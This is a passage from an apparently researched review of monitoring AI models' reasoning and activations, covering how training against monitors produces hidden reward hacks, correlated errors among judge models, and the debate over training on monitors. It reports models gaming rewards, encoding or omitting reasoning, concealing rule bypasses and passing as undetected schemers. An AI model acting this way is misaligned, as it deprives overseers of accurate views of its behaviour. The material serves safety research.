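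A policy could earn this reward by inventing a private code, in which harmless-looking phrases stand for particular answers. To discourage this, the full method also penalizes changes in which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning:

| Policy | Hacks | Programs that really pass | Hacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to avoid the monitor | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
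| Informative reasoning rewarded | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| The same, with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the penalty, undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%. Most of the drop came from the policy hacking less, since the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks. Anwar and colleagues call this replacement, and use revelation for cases where the policy keeps hacking but discloses it. The method also restored 56% of the monitorability that gpt-oss-120b had lost on science questions when it learned to reason briefly, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

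A more obvious approach is to reward the policy when a monitor correctly judges it. According to Anwar and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found only limited and inconsistent gains from this, possibly because a yes-or-no signal gives little guidance on how the reasoning should change.

Reasoning missing from the text is less worrying if a hack takes a lot of thought. In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text gives a complete and accurate picture. Anthropic claims only that the model doesn't appear to reliably hide the step-by-step thinking it does in its reasoning text. If a topic is absent from the text, the model can think about it only within its internal computation for each token, which limits how complex the thinking can be.

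This argument barely applies to simple hacks, because giving Gemini a score of 0.9 or copying an expected answer from a visible test takes no intermediate steps. Models also have thoughts about their situation that they don't write down. Transformer's news story *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools indicated Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts without mentioning it in its reasoning. In those cases, a monitor that read activations had evidence that a monitor that read only the text lacked.

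### How monitorable current models are

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that its reasoning was substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test. In intervention tests, researchers change something, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer. In process tests, the monitor has to identify which steps the model took to solve a problem that has few possible solutions. In outcome tests, it has to identify a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats. For each test, one monitor reads only the reasoning, another reads only the actions and answers, and a third reads all three. The summary measure is again g-mean².

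Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the monitor that saw only reasoning, and usually with the one that saw everything. It scored higher with the monitor that saw only actions, but that gain isn't always reassuring. In one task both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra scored higher because it hid the leak less skillfully.

Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap largely closed in several tests but remained in two others, even for long reasoning. In one of those two, on health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In some coding tasks, Astra described a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, whereas Sol had more openly described it as bypassing a rule. OpenAI doesn't consider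 this clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

The monitor in these tests was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models compared. Because the monitor shared all its weights with Sol, it may have been able to interpret Sol's reasoning more easily than Astra's.

Astra can also do much more without any reasoning text. OpenAI cites results from the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the tasks Astra can manage this way may have become about ten times longer. As models do more without writing out their reasoning, the argument from necessity gives less reason to rely on a monitor.

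Another warning sign is controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra was also better than Sol at avoiding detection in tests where the models were explicitly asked to do so.

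The cause of the decline is still unknown. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant pressure acted directly on Astra's reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture weren't responsible. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI had earlier found that a small open model's fell by more than a factor of ten. Spillover from rewards on outputs could explain a decline without direct pressure, but so could Astra's greater ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI's evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

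### When graders saw the reasoning

Even companies that intend to keep reasoning out of the reward have repeatedly failed to do so. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added to its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 that it was still not training on the chain of thought. Four months later, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that computes rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases this code included preference models, whose scores could depend on the content of the reasoning. The error was confined to computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems, but it also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

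Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists an earlier error of this kind that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. It also describes exposure during the training of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid it. According to a news report on Webull, Anthropic later gave a figure of at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and new controls are meant to bring exposure below 0.1%.

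The same Redwood post praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning of several of its models too, including in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories. OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and its monitorability measure stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, it repeated the training and saw no change in that measure.

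Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion that serious damage is unlikely. The reviewer says the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the disclosure had raised. What remains is mainly a problem of scale. Two versions of a grader with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time, so OpenAI's comparison could miss an effect on 1% of scores. If the whole run used ten trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's guess, such an effect could still reach

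10 trillion × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens.

The reviewer mainly worries that the model learned to stop mentioning something rare, such as a misaligned goal. A general monitorability score might not change in that case. The reviewer puts the chance of this kind of suppression at roughly 3%.

Finding reasoning that has been exposed to the reward code isn't technically difficult. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the code receives. If 8% of all examples contain reasoning, the chance of missing it in all 100 is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. If only 0.01% do, the chance of finding even one is about 1%, so developers need an automated test for rare cases. They can change the reasoning, keep the answer the same and check whether the reward changes.

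This test can't detect spillover, because when spillover occurs the reward does ignore the reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Redwood post, guesses that Anthropic's models write down less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, and that the accidents aren't the main reason. The models sometimes reason in their answers and don't sharply separate the two, so training on answers also shapes their reasoning. Redwood Research adds that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which can pass on uninformative reasoning even to models whose own rewards were computed without access to the reasoning.

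## How independent separate monitors are

A developer can avoid sharing weights with the policy or the reward model by building the monitor from a different network or by using a check that involves no network.

The case for doing so rests on a result from the normal model. In that model, outputs that training favors are no more likely than others to fool a monitor whose errors are uncorrelated with the reward signal's, as long as the monitor's scores aren't used in training.

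For yes-or-no verdicts, the benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose the reward and the monitor each misjudge a share p of outputs, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. Among the outputs that the reward misjudges, the monitor also misjudges a share

p + ρ(1 − p).

With p = 8%, a monitor misses 8% of the reward's mistakes if its errors are independent of the reward's, 26% if ρ = 0.2, and about 60% if ρ = 0.56.

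Separate weights don't guarantee a low ρ. Two networks can learn the same mistake from similar data, or do badly on the same hard cases, so researchers have to measure how much independence separate weights provide.

### Reward models from separate pretraining runs

In the cleanest controlled experiment, *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used small models. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five runs differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each of the five models with five further seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

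On ordinary validation data, these 25 models were almost equally accurate. For the largest size, accuracy on a summarization task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models' scores diverged when one reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers and the others scored its choice. Models from the same pretraining run scored the chosen answers lower than that model did, and models from other runs scored them significantly lower still. The gap didn't disappear at larger sizes. A monitor that shares the reward model's pretraining run would therefore miss some of the overrating that a monitor from another run would detect.

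Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

The team also averaged five reward models. In the summarization task with the largest models, answers picked by a single reward model beat the starting policy's answers 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%. Averaging across fine-tuning seeds thus removed about 14% of the losses, and averaging across pretraining runs removed about 32%.

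These win rates come from a larger T5 model trained on the same human preferences, so it may have shared some of the reward models' errors. With PaLM-2-Large, a Google model not trained on those preferences, as the judge instead, averaged rewards still did better than single ones, but the evaluation revealed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

### Hacks that fooled the whole group

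Eisenstein and colleagues found several hacks that averaging reward models didn't prevent, even when the models came from separate pretraining runs. In the helpful-assistant task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and people had preferred them no more often than other answers. After reinforcement learning against the averaged reward, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Three of the five reward models produced a similar rise when used alone, which was enough to make the averaged reward favor lists.

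In the summarization task, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the policy was rewarded for factual accuracy, it learned to write short summaries with few numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

The team's explanation is that the reward models disagree mainly about cases close to their training examples. A policy can move far beyond those cases, into a region where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. For example, the people who compared summaries slightly preferred longer ones, and every reward model extended that preference to lengths nobody had judged.

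However, a new seed changes very little. All of these models had the same architecture, text source and preference data, so a monitor from another company might do better.

### Models from different makers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

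Coming from the same company explained little of this agreement. On the smaller leaderboard, it raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. Models from different companies may also share an origin. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

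Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They compared 130 models using a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions, so only agreement above 82% is evidence of similarity. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

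Newer models continue the trend. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from the benchmark RewardBench, with each model picking the better answer in every pair. The three models were right 91 to 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that correlation, a monitor misses about 60% of the reward's mistakes. Across all six leading models in the study, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs of models from different makers and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

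Adding more judges doesn't help much. With an average correlation of ρ, n judges provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For the three leading models this is 1.4, and at ρ = 0.56 no number of judges could take it above 1.8. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, obtained 2.2 for nine judges from seven model families, who had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, not the 99.99% that independent judges would achieve. Some items are harder than others, but this explained only 7 to 14% of the panel's shortfall.

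Mistakes in the reference labels could account for part of the high correlation among accurate judges. Suppose that 2% of the labels are wrong, and that two judges otherwise err independently on 6% of pairs. Both judges then appear wrong on most of the mislabeled pairs, which alone produces a correlation of about 0.2. Hossain and colleagues checked that wrong labels hardly affect their estimate for ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many errors (on 37% of pairs) that a few bad labels made little difference. The true correlation for the leading models may therefore be lower than 0.56.

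Weaker models' mistakes overlap less with those of leading models. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open-weight one was only 0.07. But the open-weight models were also wrong on about 34% of pairs, which limits their use as monitors. Based on these figures, a small open-weight monitor would miss about 45% of a leading judge's mistakes, while a second leading model would miss 60%. The open-weight monitor would also wrongly dispute about 33% of the judge's correct verdicts, compared with 3.5% for the second leading model.

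All these correlations come from fixed sets of questions and answers, so they don't show how often two makers' models would agree on outputs that training has optimized against one of them. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this kind of agreement between models trained with different seeds.

### Judges that favor related models

A monitor's errors can also depend on which model wrote the text. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge free-text answers without an answer key. It accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's own received higher scores, even after the team controlled for accuracy.

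A judge that often prefers answers from its own model family may be biased, or those answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. Judges from four open-weight families each compared answers from all four. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other three. The effect remained after controlling for quality, including with human labels.

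Familiarity may partly explain the family effect. The judges assigned roughly twice the probability per token to text from their own family. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect shrank by 61%, though this doesn't prove that familiarity causes the effect.

Shared training data seems to matter more than belonging to the same model family. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favor related models. On its scale, the bias averaged 19.3% when the model had learned from text the judge had written, 8.9% when the two came from the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series in one family. A developer who fine-tunes a policy on another model's outputs should therefore hesitate to use that model as the monitor, even if different companies made the two. If the reward also comes from a judge in the monitor's family, the judge and the monitor may both overrate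 the policy for the same reason.

### Programs by separate authors

Engineers have tested a similar idea in software. In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of the same program, and a vote among the versions decides each output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and agreed not to discuss it with one another. After passing an initial test, every program was correct on more than 99% of a million random cases, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected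 from their failure rates if the failures had been independent.

The common failures occurred at more than one university, and the specification didn't cause the shared faults that the paper describes. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Some parts could likewise be harder for both a reward model and a monitor, however separately they were built.

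Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accuse some of them of misdescribing it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, and their results support the original finding. They tested 48 programs that agents had written to the same specification and counted 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

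Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on average on 387 of the million cases, and a vote among three failed on 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that voting among programs from twelve language models achieved 43 to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

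Independence is hardest to verify when the required failure rate is extremely low, which is also when safety depends on it most. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence in such cases. For example, if a reward and a monitor each fail on one in 1,000 outputs and their failures are independent, both should fail together on one in a million. Testing that would take several million outputs with reliable labels.

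### What agreement can't reveal

Developers sometimes treat disagreement among judges as a sign of reward hacking. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all of them share. Suppose three judges give an answer 8, 8 and 9 points. The answer may deserve about 8, or it may deserve 4 and all three judges overrate it by at least 4. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can tell the cases apart, and a developer needs some outside measure of quality.

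Averaging has the same limitation. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of J judges has an error variance of

v = σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

As the number of judges J grows, the variance v of their average error approaches ρσ², where σ² is the variance of each judge's error and ρ is the correlation between judges' errors. When a developer picks the best of K answers by average score, the winner's expected overrating, apart from any constant bias, is at most √(2v log K), provided the errors don't have heavy tails. At ρ = 0.56, even an unlimited number of judges would lower this bound by only about a quarter compared with a single judge.

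Two 2026 papers use outside judges to look for reward hacking in rubric-based training, where a judge model checks outputs against a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares the training judge with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose verdicts never enter the reward. The panel counts a criterion as met only if all three models agree. The comparison exposes hacks that fool only the training judge, but it misses any hack that fools all four judges, because the training judge's score then matches the panel's.

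*Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It looks at whether the two scores diverge during training, not at the size of the gap, because a constant bias in either judge can't create or remove a divergence. A bias that both judges share could still hide a divergence if its effect grows during training. For instance, if both judges overrate lists, both scores rise as the policy writes more of them.

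A good outside measure can also be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two models from different families as outside measures. The correlation between the models' rankings was 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the two can't both have followed quality closely on the open-ended prompts.

### Options ranked by what they share

The least independent monitor is another head on the reward model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten heads, each with 2,048 weights, on one frozen language model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which ensembles that also added small sets of trainable weights to the inner layers prevented reward hacking better than ensembles of heads.

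This table assumes that the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences:

| Monitor | What it still shares with the reward | Evidence about its independence |
|---|---|---|
| Another head | All hidden layers, and usually the preference data | Can't separate answers with the same final hidden state |
| Another fine-tuning seed | Pretrained weights and preference data | Averaging five raised the win rate from 85.3% to 87.3% (Eisenstein and colleagues) |
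| Another pretraining run | Architecture, source of text and preference data | Averaging five raised it to 90%, but some hacks remained |
| Another maker and other data | Similar training methods and probably much of the same public text | Error correlation of 0.56 among three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) |
| Tests of behavior | The task description, and perhaps its author's oversights | Exposed widespread cheating when rewards and monitor scores both looked good |
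| Human review | The tastes and misconceptions behind the preference data | 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for people, 2.2 to 2.5 for nine models (Kohli) |

The first four rows follow from how developers build the monitors, but the order of the last two depends on the reward. If a reward model has learned that people prefer a confident tone, a human reviewer may make the same mistake, but tone doesn't affect a test that runs the code. If a test runner supplies the reward, hidden tests by the same author may omit the same cases, and a human reader is more likely to notice the omission. The figures for people also make them look better than they are, because Kohli defines the correct answer as the majority view of 100 annotators, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct.

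Training monitors with different seeds doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model with different seeds. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in the same test.

### What an outside monitor can't see

A monitor that shares nothing with the policy also has no access to what a decision relied on. For example, a policy might answer medical questions by repeating whatever the patient suggests. When the patient is right, its answer may match, word for word, the answer of a policy that weighed the symptoms. A monitor that reads only the answer must give both the same score. A probe on the policy's activations might tell them apart, because it reads the computation as well as the answer.

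An outside monitor can partly make up for this by repeating the question with a different suggestion and comparing the answers. But the comparison takes extra runs, and the developer has to guess which feature of the prompt to change. If the policy responds to a feature nobody thought to change, such as the name of the company that wrote a text, the comparison won't reveal it.

Goel and colleagues compare models by their outputs, partly because this works across architectures and for closed models. They cite an argument that similar mechanisms produce similar mistakes, so comparing mistakes can substitute for comparing mechanisms. This is reasonable when comparing two models over thousands of questions, but it does little to explain why a policy gave one particular answer.

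A separate monitor also takes more compute to run than a probe, because it must process the whole text itself. Pretraining a new model just to get a more independent monitor takes even more.

### How training on the monitor ends its independence

In the normal model, even a monitor with independent errors began to overrate outputs once its scores entered the reward. The same happens with yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose 1 output in 100 is bad but still gets a high reward, and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of these because of a quirk unrelated to the reward's errors. If the monitor stays out of training, the policy gains nothing by exploiting the quirk, so the monitor should keep catching about 99% of the bad outputs.

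If the monitor's verdict enters the reward with a large enough penalty, the only hacks that still earn a high reward are the 1 in 10,000 outputs that both the original reward signal and the monitor misjudge. A training run with 100,000 responses would include about ten such outputs by chance. Because they earn a high reward, training makes similar outputs more likely. The two checks were independent on the starting policy's outputs, but both are wrong about the hacks that survive training.

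Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, observed this kind of failure with several evaluators. They trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics without an answer key. The reward was the log-probability an evaluator assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. When the policy evaluated itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed with longer training while the reward kept rising. Solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

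They then averaged the scores of four evaluators from four makers: the policy itself and frozen Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, because the policy had again found stock ways of arguing, which most of the evaluators accepted. The evaluators were small, and one of them was the policy, so accuracy might have held up longer with a stronger group.

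Theory offers no firm protection here. Afrin and Shihab's limits on overrating still hold when a search adapts to earlier scores, but only if the judges' errors stay as small and as well centered as before, whatever the search has already found. They warn that this condition can fail when a policy and its evaluators change together during training.

Giving the evaluator a few correct answers worked better than adding more evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts gave it the correct answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable in long training, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The evaluator could check results on those problems against the correct answers, so a persuasive argument probably did little to raise the reward.

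## The dispute over training on monitors

Training on a monitor may improve the policy, but it usually makes the monitor less accurate. Researchers disagree about whether developers should ever accept that loss of accuracy for monitors that read a model's reasoning or activations. Much of the argument took place on blogs and forums before anyone had run the relevant experiments, and researchers can now test several of its premises.

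### The rule against it

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute stated the basic objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Yudkowsky argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Yudkowsky also doesn't think keeping the detector out of training is enough, because knowing that a medium-strength system plans to kill people doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger system that has no such plan.

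The objection rests on two empirical premises, that the detector misses some bad thoughts and that training can lead the model to them. It leaves open how much of the training pressure removes bad thoughts and how much conceals them. Yudkowsky's description would fit a method that removed 99 bad thoughts for every one it concealed, as well as a method that concealed 99 for every one it removed.

Zvi Mowshowitz turned the objection into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). If a model produces an output X by some method M, and a technique T analyzes M, developers may train on X but never on M or T. Mowshowitz argues that developers need T to find out whether the model is misbehaving, and that training on T teaches the model to defeat it. Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes the rule in full.

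This rule depends on two further premises, and the evidence for both is mixed. The first is that training on T always seriously damages T. In experiments by Fel and colleagues, training did serious damage when gradients flowed through a probe's score, but much less when the score was used only as a reward. The second is that training on X leaves T intact, but *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that pressure on outputs can also make reasoning less informative.

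The researcher John Wentworth goes further than Mowshowitz. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a survey of the dispute, he opposes even training on human ratings of outputs, because that too rewards bad behavior that looks good. His position is consistent, but it rules out the methods that leading developers now use to make models behave well. He would instead write the goal directly into the network, which requires a much deeper understanding of model internals than anyone has.

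### The case for using internals

Some properties are hard to judge from a model's outputs. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* gives the example of honesty, because an answer rarely shows whether the model believes it, while a probe can often detect a lie. Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) adds the question of whether a model behaved well only because it recognized that it was in training.

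Nanda, a co-author of the study by Wong and colleagues, calls the rule an "isolated demand for rigor". All training optimizes some proxy for what developers want. By convention, developers may base that proxy on outputs but not on reasoning or activations, and Nanda sees no principled reason to draw the line there.

Bronson Schoen replied that there is such a reason, in a comment that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reproduces. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the reasoning behind them and the activations behind the reasoning, but one who trains on activations has nothing further back to check. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful technique until someone proves that it hides misbehavior, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

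Nanda answers that "internals" covers many tools, some of which may keep working when others fail. Fel and colleagues' results with refitted probes support this, at least for small models, but they don't address Schoen's worry about companies' incentives.

In February 2026, Nanda thought that leading companies were unlikely to train on internals soon because this would complicate their software. A commenter estimated that the work would take a few days, and pointed out that a reward model with a linear head is basically a probe on the last layer. The comparison is only partly fair, because the head reads the reward model's own activations, which makes it more like a probe on a separate network than a probe on the policy.

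Tom McGrath, a co-founder of Goodfire, makes a more ambitious case in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). Training examples teach more than developers intend. For example, a model trained on mathematics solutions written in pirate speech gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate. McGrath wants to use interpretability tools to see what each example would change in the model, and then keep only the changes developers want.

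Deleting the pirate direction from the update fails because the model learns pirate speech by another route. Goodfire therefore aims at "not fighting backprop", meaning its methods shouldn't work against what gradient descent pushes the model to learn. Nanda explains that this could help because a monitor must be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well on a task. If there is also an honest way, the monitor only has to be harder to break than the honest way is to learn.

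Whether the policy can find an honest solution depends on the task. Goodfire's number puzzle had an easy one, but the policy often couldn't find one for the harder programming problems that Wong and colleagues used. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* questions whether the company is managing the risks properly. McGrath concedes that the proposed safeguards are still hypothetical and would need extensive testing before any use on a leading model.

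### Separate beliefs and desires

Byrnes accepts the rule against training on monitors for language models, unless interpretability someday becomes so good that no bad thought could escape detection. The defense of such training applies to a different kind of system, modeled on the human brain.

In a simplified model, a belief system represents each thought or plan as a list of numbers b, and a desire system scores it as v · b. Prediction errors change the belief system, and rewards change only v. A penalty for deception can lower the score of deceptive plans, but it can't directly change how the belief system represents them. In a language model, the same weights both represent plans and score them, so a penalty can change how the model represents deceptive plans instead of its preference for them.

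Byrnes assumes that brains work roughly like this and that engineers could build something similar. The first assumption is a claim about neuroscience, and Byrnes calls the model oversimplified. To build something similar, a commenter suggests applying a monitor's updates only to the weights responsible for desires, but nobody knows whether a language model has such weights. A frozen copy provides a cruder separation, but the network the monitor reads then never learns anything new.

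Byrnes also weakened the claim in a later correction. Deception that the monitor misses earns more reward than deception it catches, so if the missed kind happens to occur, training makes it more common. Deception that partly succeeds may also earn some reward, which lets training improve it step by step. Separating beliefs from desires removes the direct pressure on representations, but training still selects among outputs. Reward-only probes have the same weakness. Byrnes adds that human social instincts, which rely on this arrangement, are less reliably kind than they seem in theory.

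### When in training to use the monitor

Changing the order of the training stages might limit the damage. The blog Astral Codex Ten considers penalizing a concept only after ordinary training has ended. The idea is that a concept moves to a new direction because using it earns reward, so it may not move once the rewards have stopped. This approach requires that ordinary training not resume afterwards, since it would reward any bad behavior that the penalty had merely concealed. The developer could also keep the earlier version of the model and audit it.

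Evidence from probes suggests that timing alone isn't enough. Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiments had no task reward, yet the original probe still fell below chance when gradients flowed through the score.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* makes a case for the opposite order. A weak model may be unable to fake a test that a stronger one could fake easily, and values that form early may persist. Suppose that 20% of models turn out good, and that a test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. A model that passes is then good with a probability of

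0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 69%.

If early training on the test makes every finished model pass, the test becomes useless, but the developer is still better off if more than 69% of models turn out good. No experiment in the post shows that early values persist to this extent.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who advises against combining rewards on the reasoning process with rewards on outcomes. He considers process rewards fairly safe on their own, and outcome rewards tolerable while the reasoning stays readable. The survey lists the effect of the order in which the two are applied as an open experimental question.

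### How much pressure each use exerts

Mowshowitz describes the bits of optimization pressure from T as precious. The bits can be counted roughly, as an upper limit on how much information from the monitor can influence the final model:

| Use of the monitor | What its verdicts change | Information that can reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the loss, with gradients | The weights, including those behind the activations it reads | A direction of change for every activation it reads |
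| Reward | Which outputs become more probable | One score per output |
| Filtering of data | Which outputs the policy learns from | One yes or no per output |
| Choice between runs | Which finished model the developer keeps | About 3.3 bits for one choice among ten |
| Alarm that leads people to fix the environment | The task or its tests | A few human decisions |
| Audit only | Nothing | None, as long as nobody acts on the result |

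In a run as long as those of Wong and colleagues, a yes-or-no filter could pass on up to about 102,000 bits, one per response. That is about 30,000 times as much as choosing one of ten runs would pass on. The real amount is usually much smaller, because a verdict that is nearly always the same carries little information.

The number of bits also doesn't measure how much damage training on a monitor does. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that including a reasoning monitor in the reward could make agents both more capable and better behaved when optimization was light. According to work by MacDiarmid and colleagues that the survey cites, a new model trained on filtered outputs can still pick up reward hacking from them, even though filtering looks gentler than a penalty.

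Fixing the environment differs from training on the monitor because it removes the reward for cheating. If a monitor reveals that a policy can edit its tests, the developer can lock the test file, and the policy then gains nothing from trying to edit it, whether or not the monitor would notice. Developers can still accidentally select for cheating that the monitor misses, because they fix only the loopholes it reveals.

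The survey also suggests turning a detected failure into a general principle and training the model to follow it. A judge would describe the misbehavior at several levels of generality, so that the principle also covers versions that are harder to catch. According to the survey, this should cause less concealment than a plain penalty, but it doesn't report a test.

### Ten runs and one imperfect monitor

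MacDermott's example in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* favored discarding models that fail a test over training on the test. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* provides a way to calculate when training might be worthwhile instead. A schemer is a model that pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Suppose that ten training runs produce five good models, three schemers that the monitor detects and two that it misses. Seven models pass, and two of those, or 29%, are bad. The developer can discard the three flagged models or train them against the monitor:

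| What happens to the three flagged models | Good | Bad but passing | Bad share of those that pass | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer discards them | 5 | 2 | 29% | 1 |
| Training makes all three good | 8 | 2 | 20% | 1.6 |
| Training fixes two and conceals one | 7 | 3 | 30% | 0.93 |
| Training conceals all three | 5 | 5 | 50% | 0.4 |

R is the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of good models to undetected schemers. In this example, a replacement that passes the monitor has a five-sevenths chance of being good, so training does better than discarding only if it fixes more than five-sevenths of the flagged models.

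The post sets a stricter condition, that training must not raise the chance of an undetected schemer above its original level. Let a, w and s be the original shares of good models, detected schemers and undetected ones. After training, the undetected share is s/(s + R · a). It is no higher than s if s + R · a is at least 1, and since a + w + s = 1, this means

R ≥ 1 + w/a.

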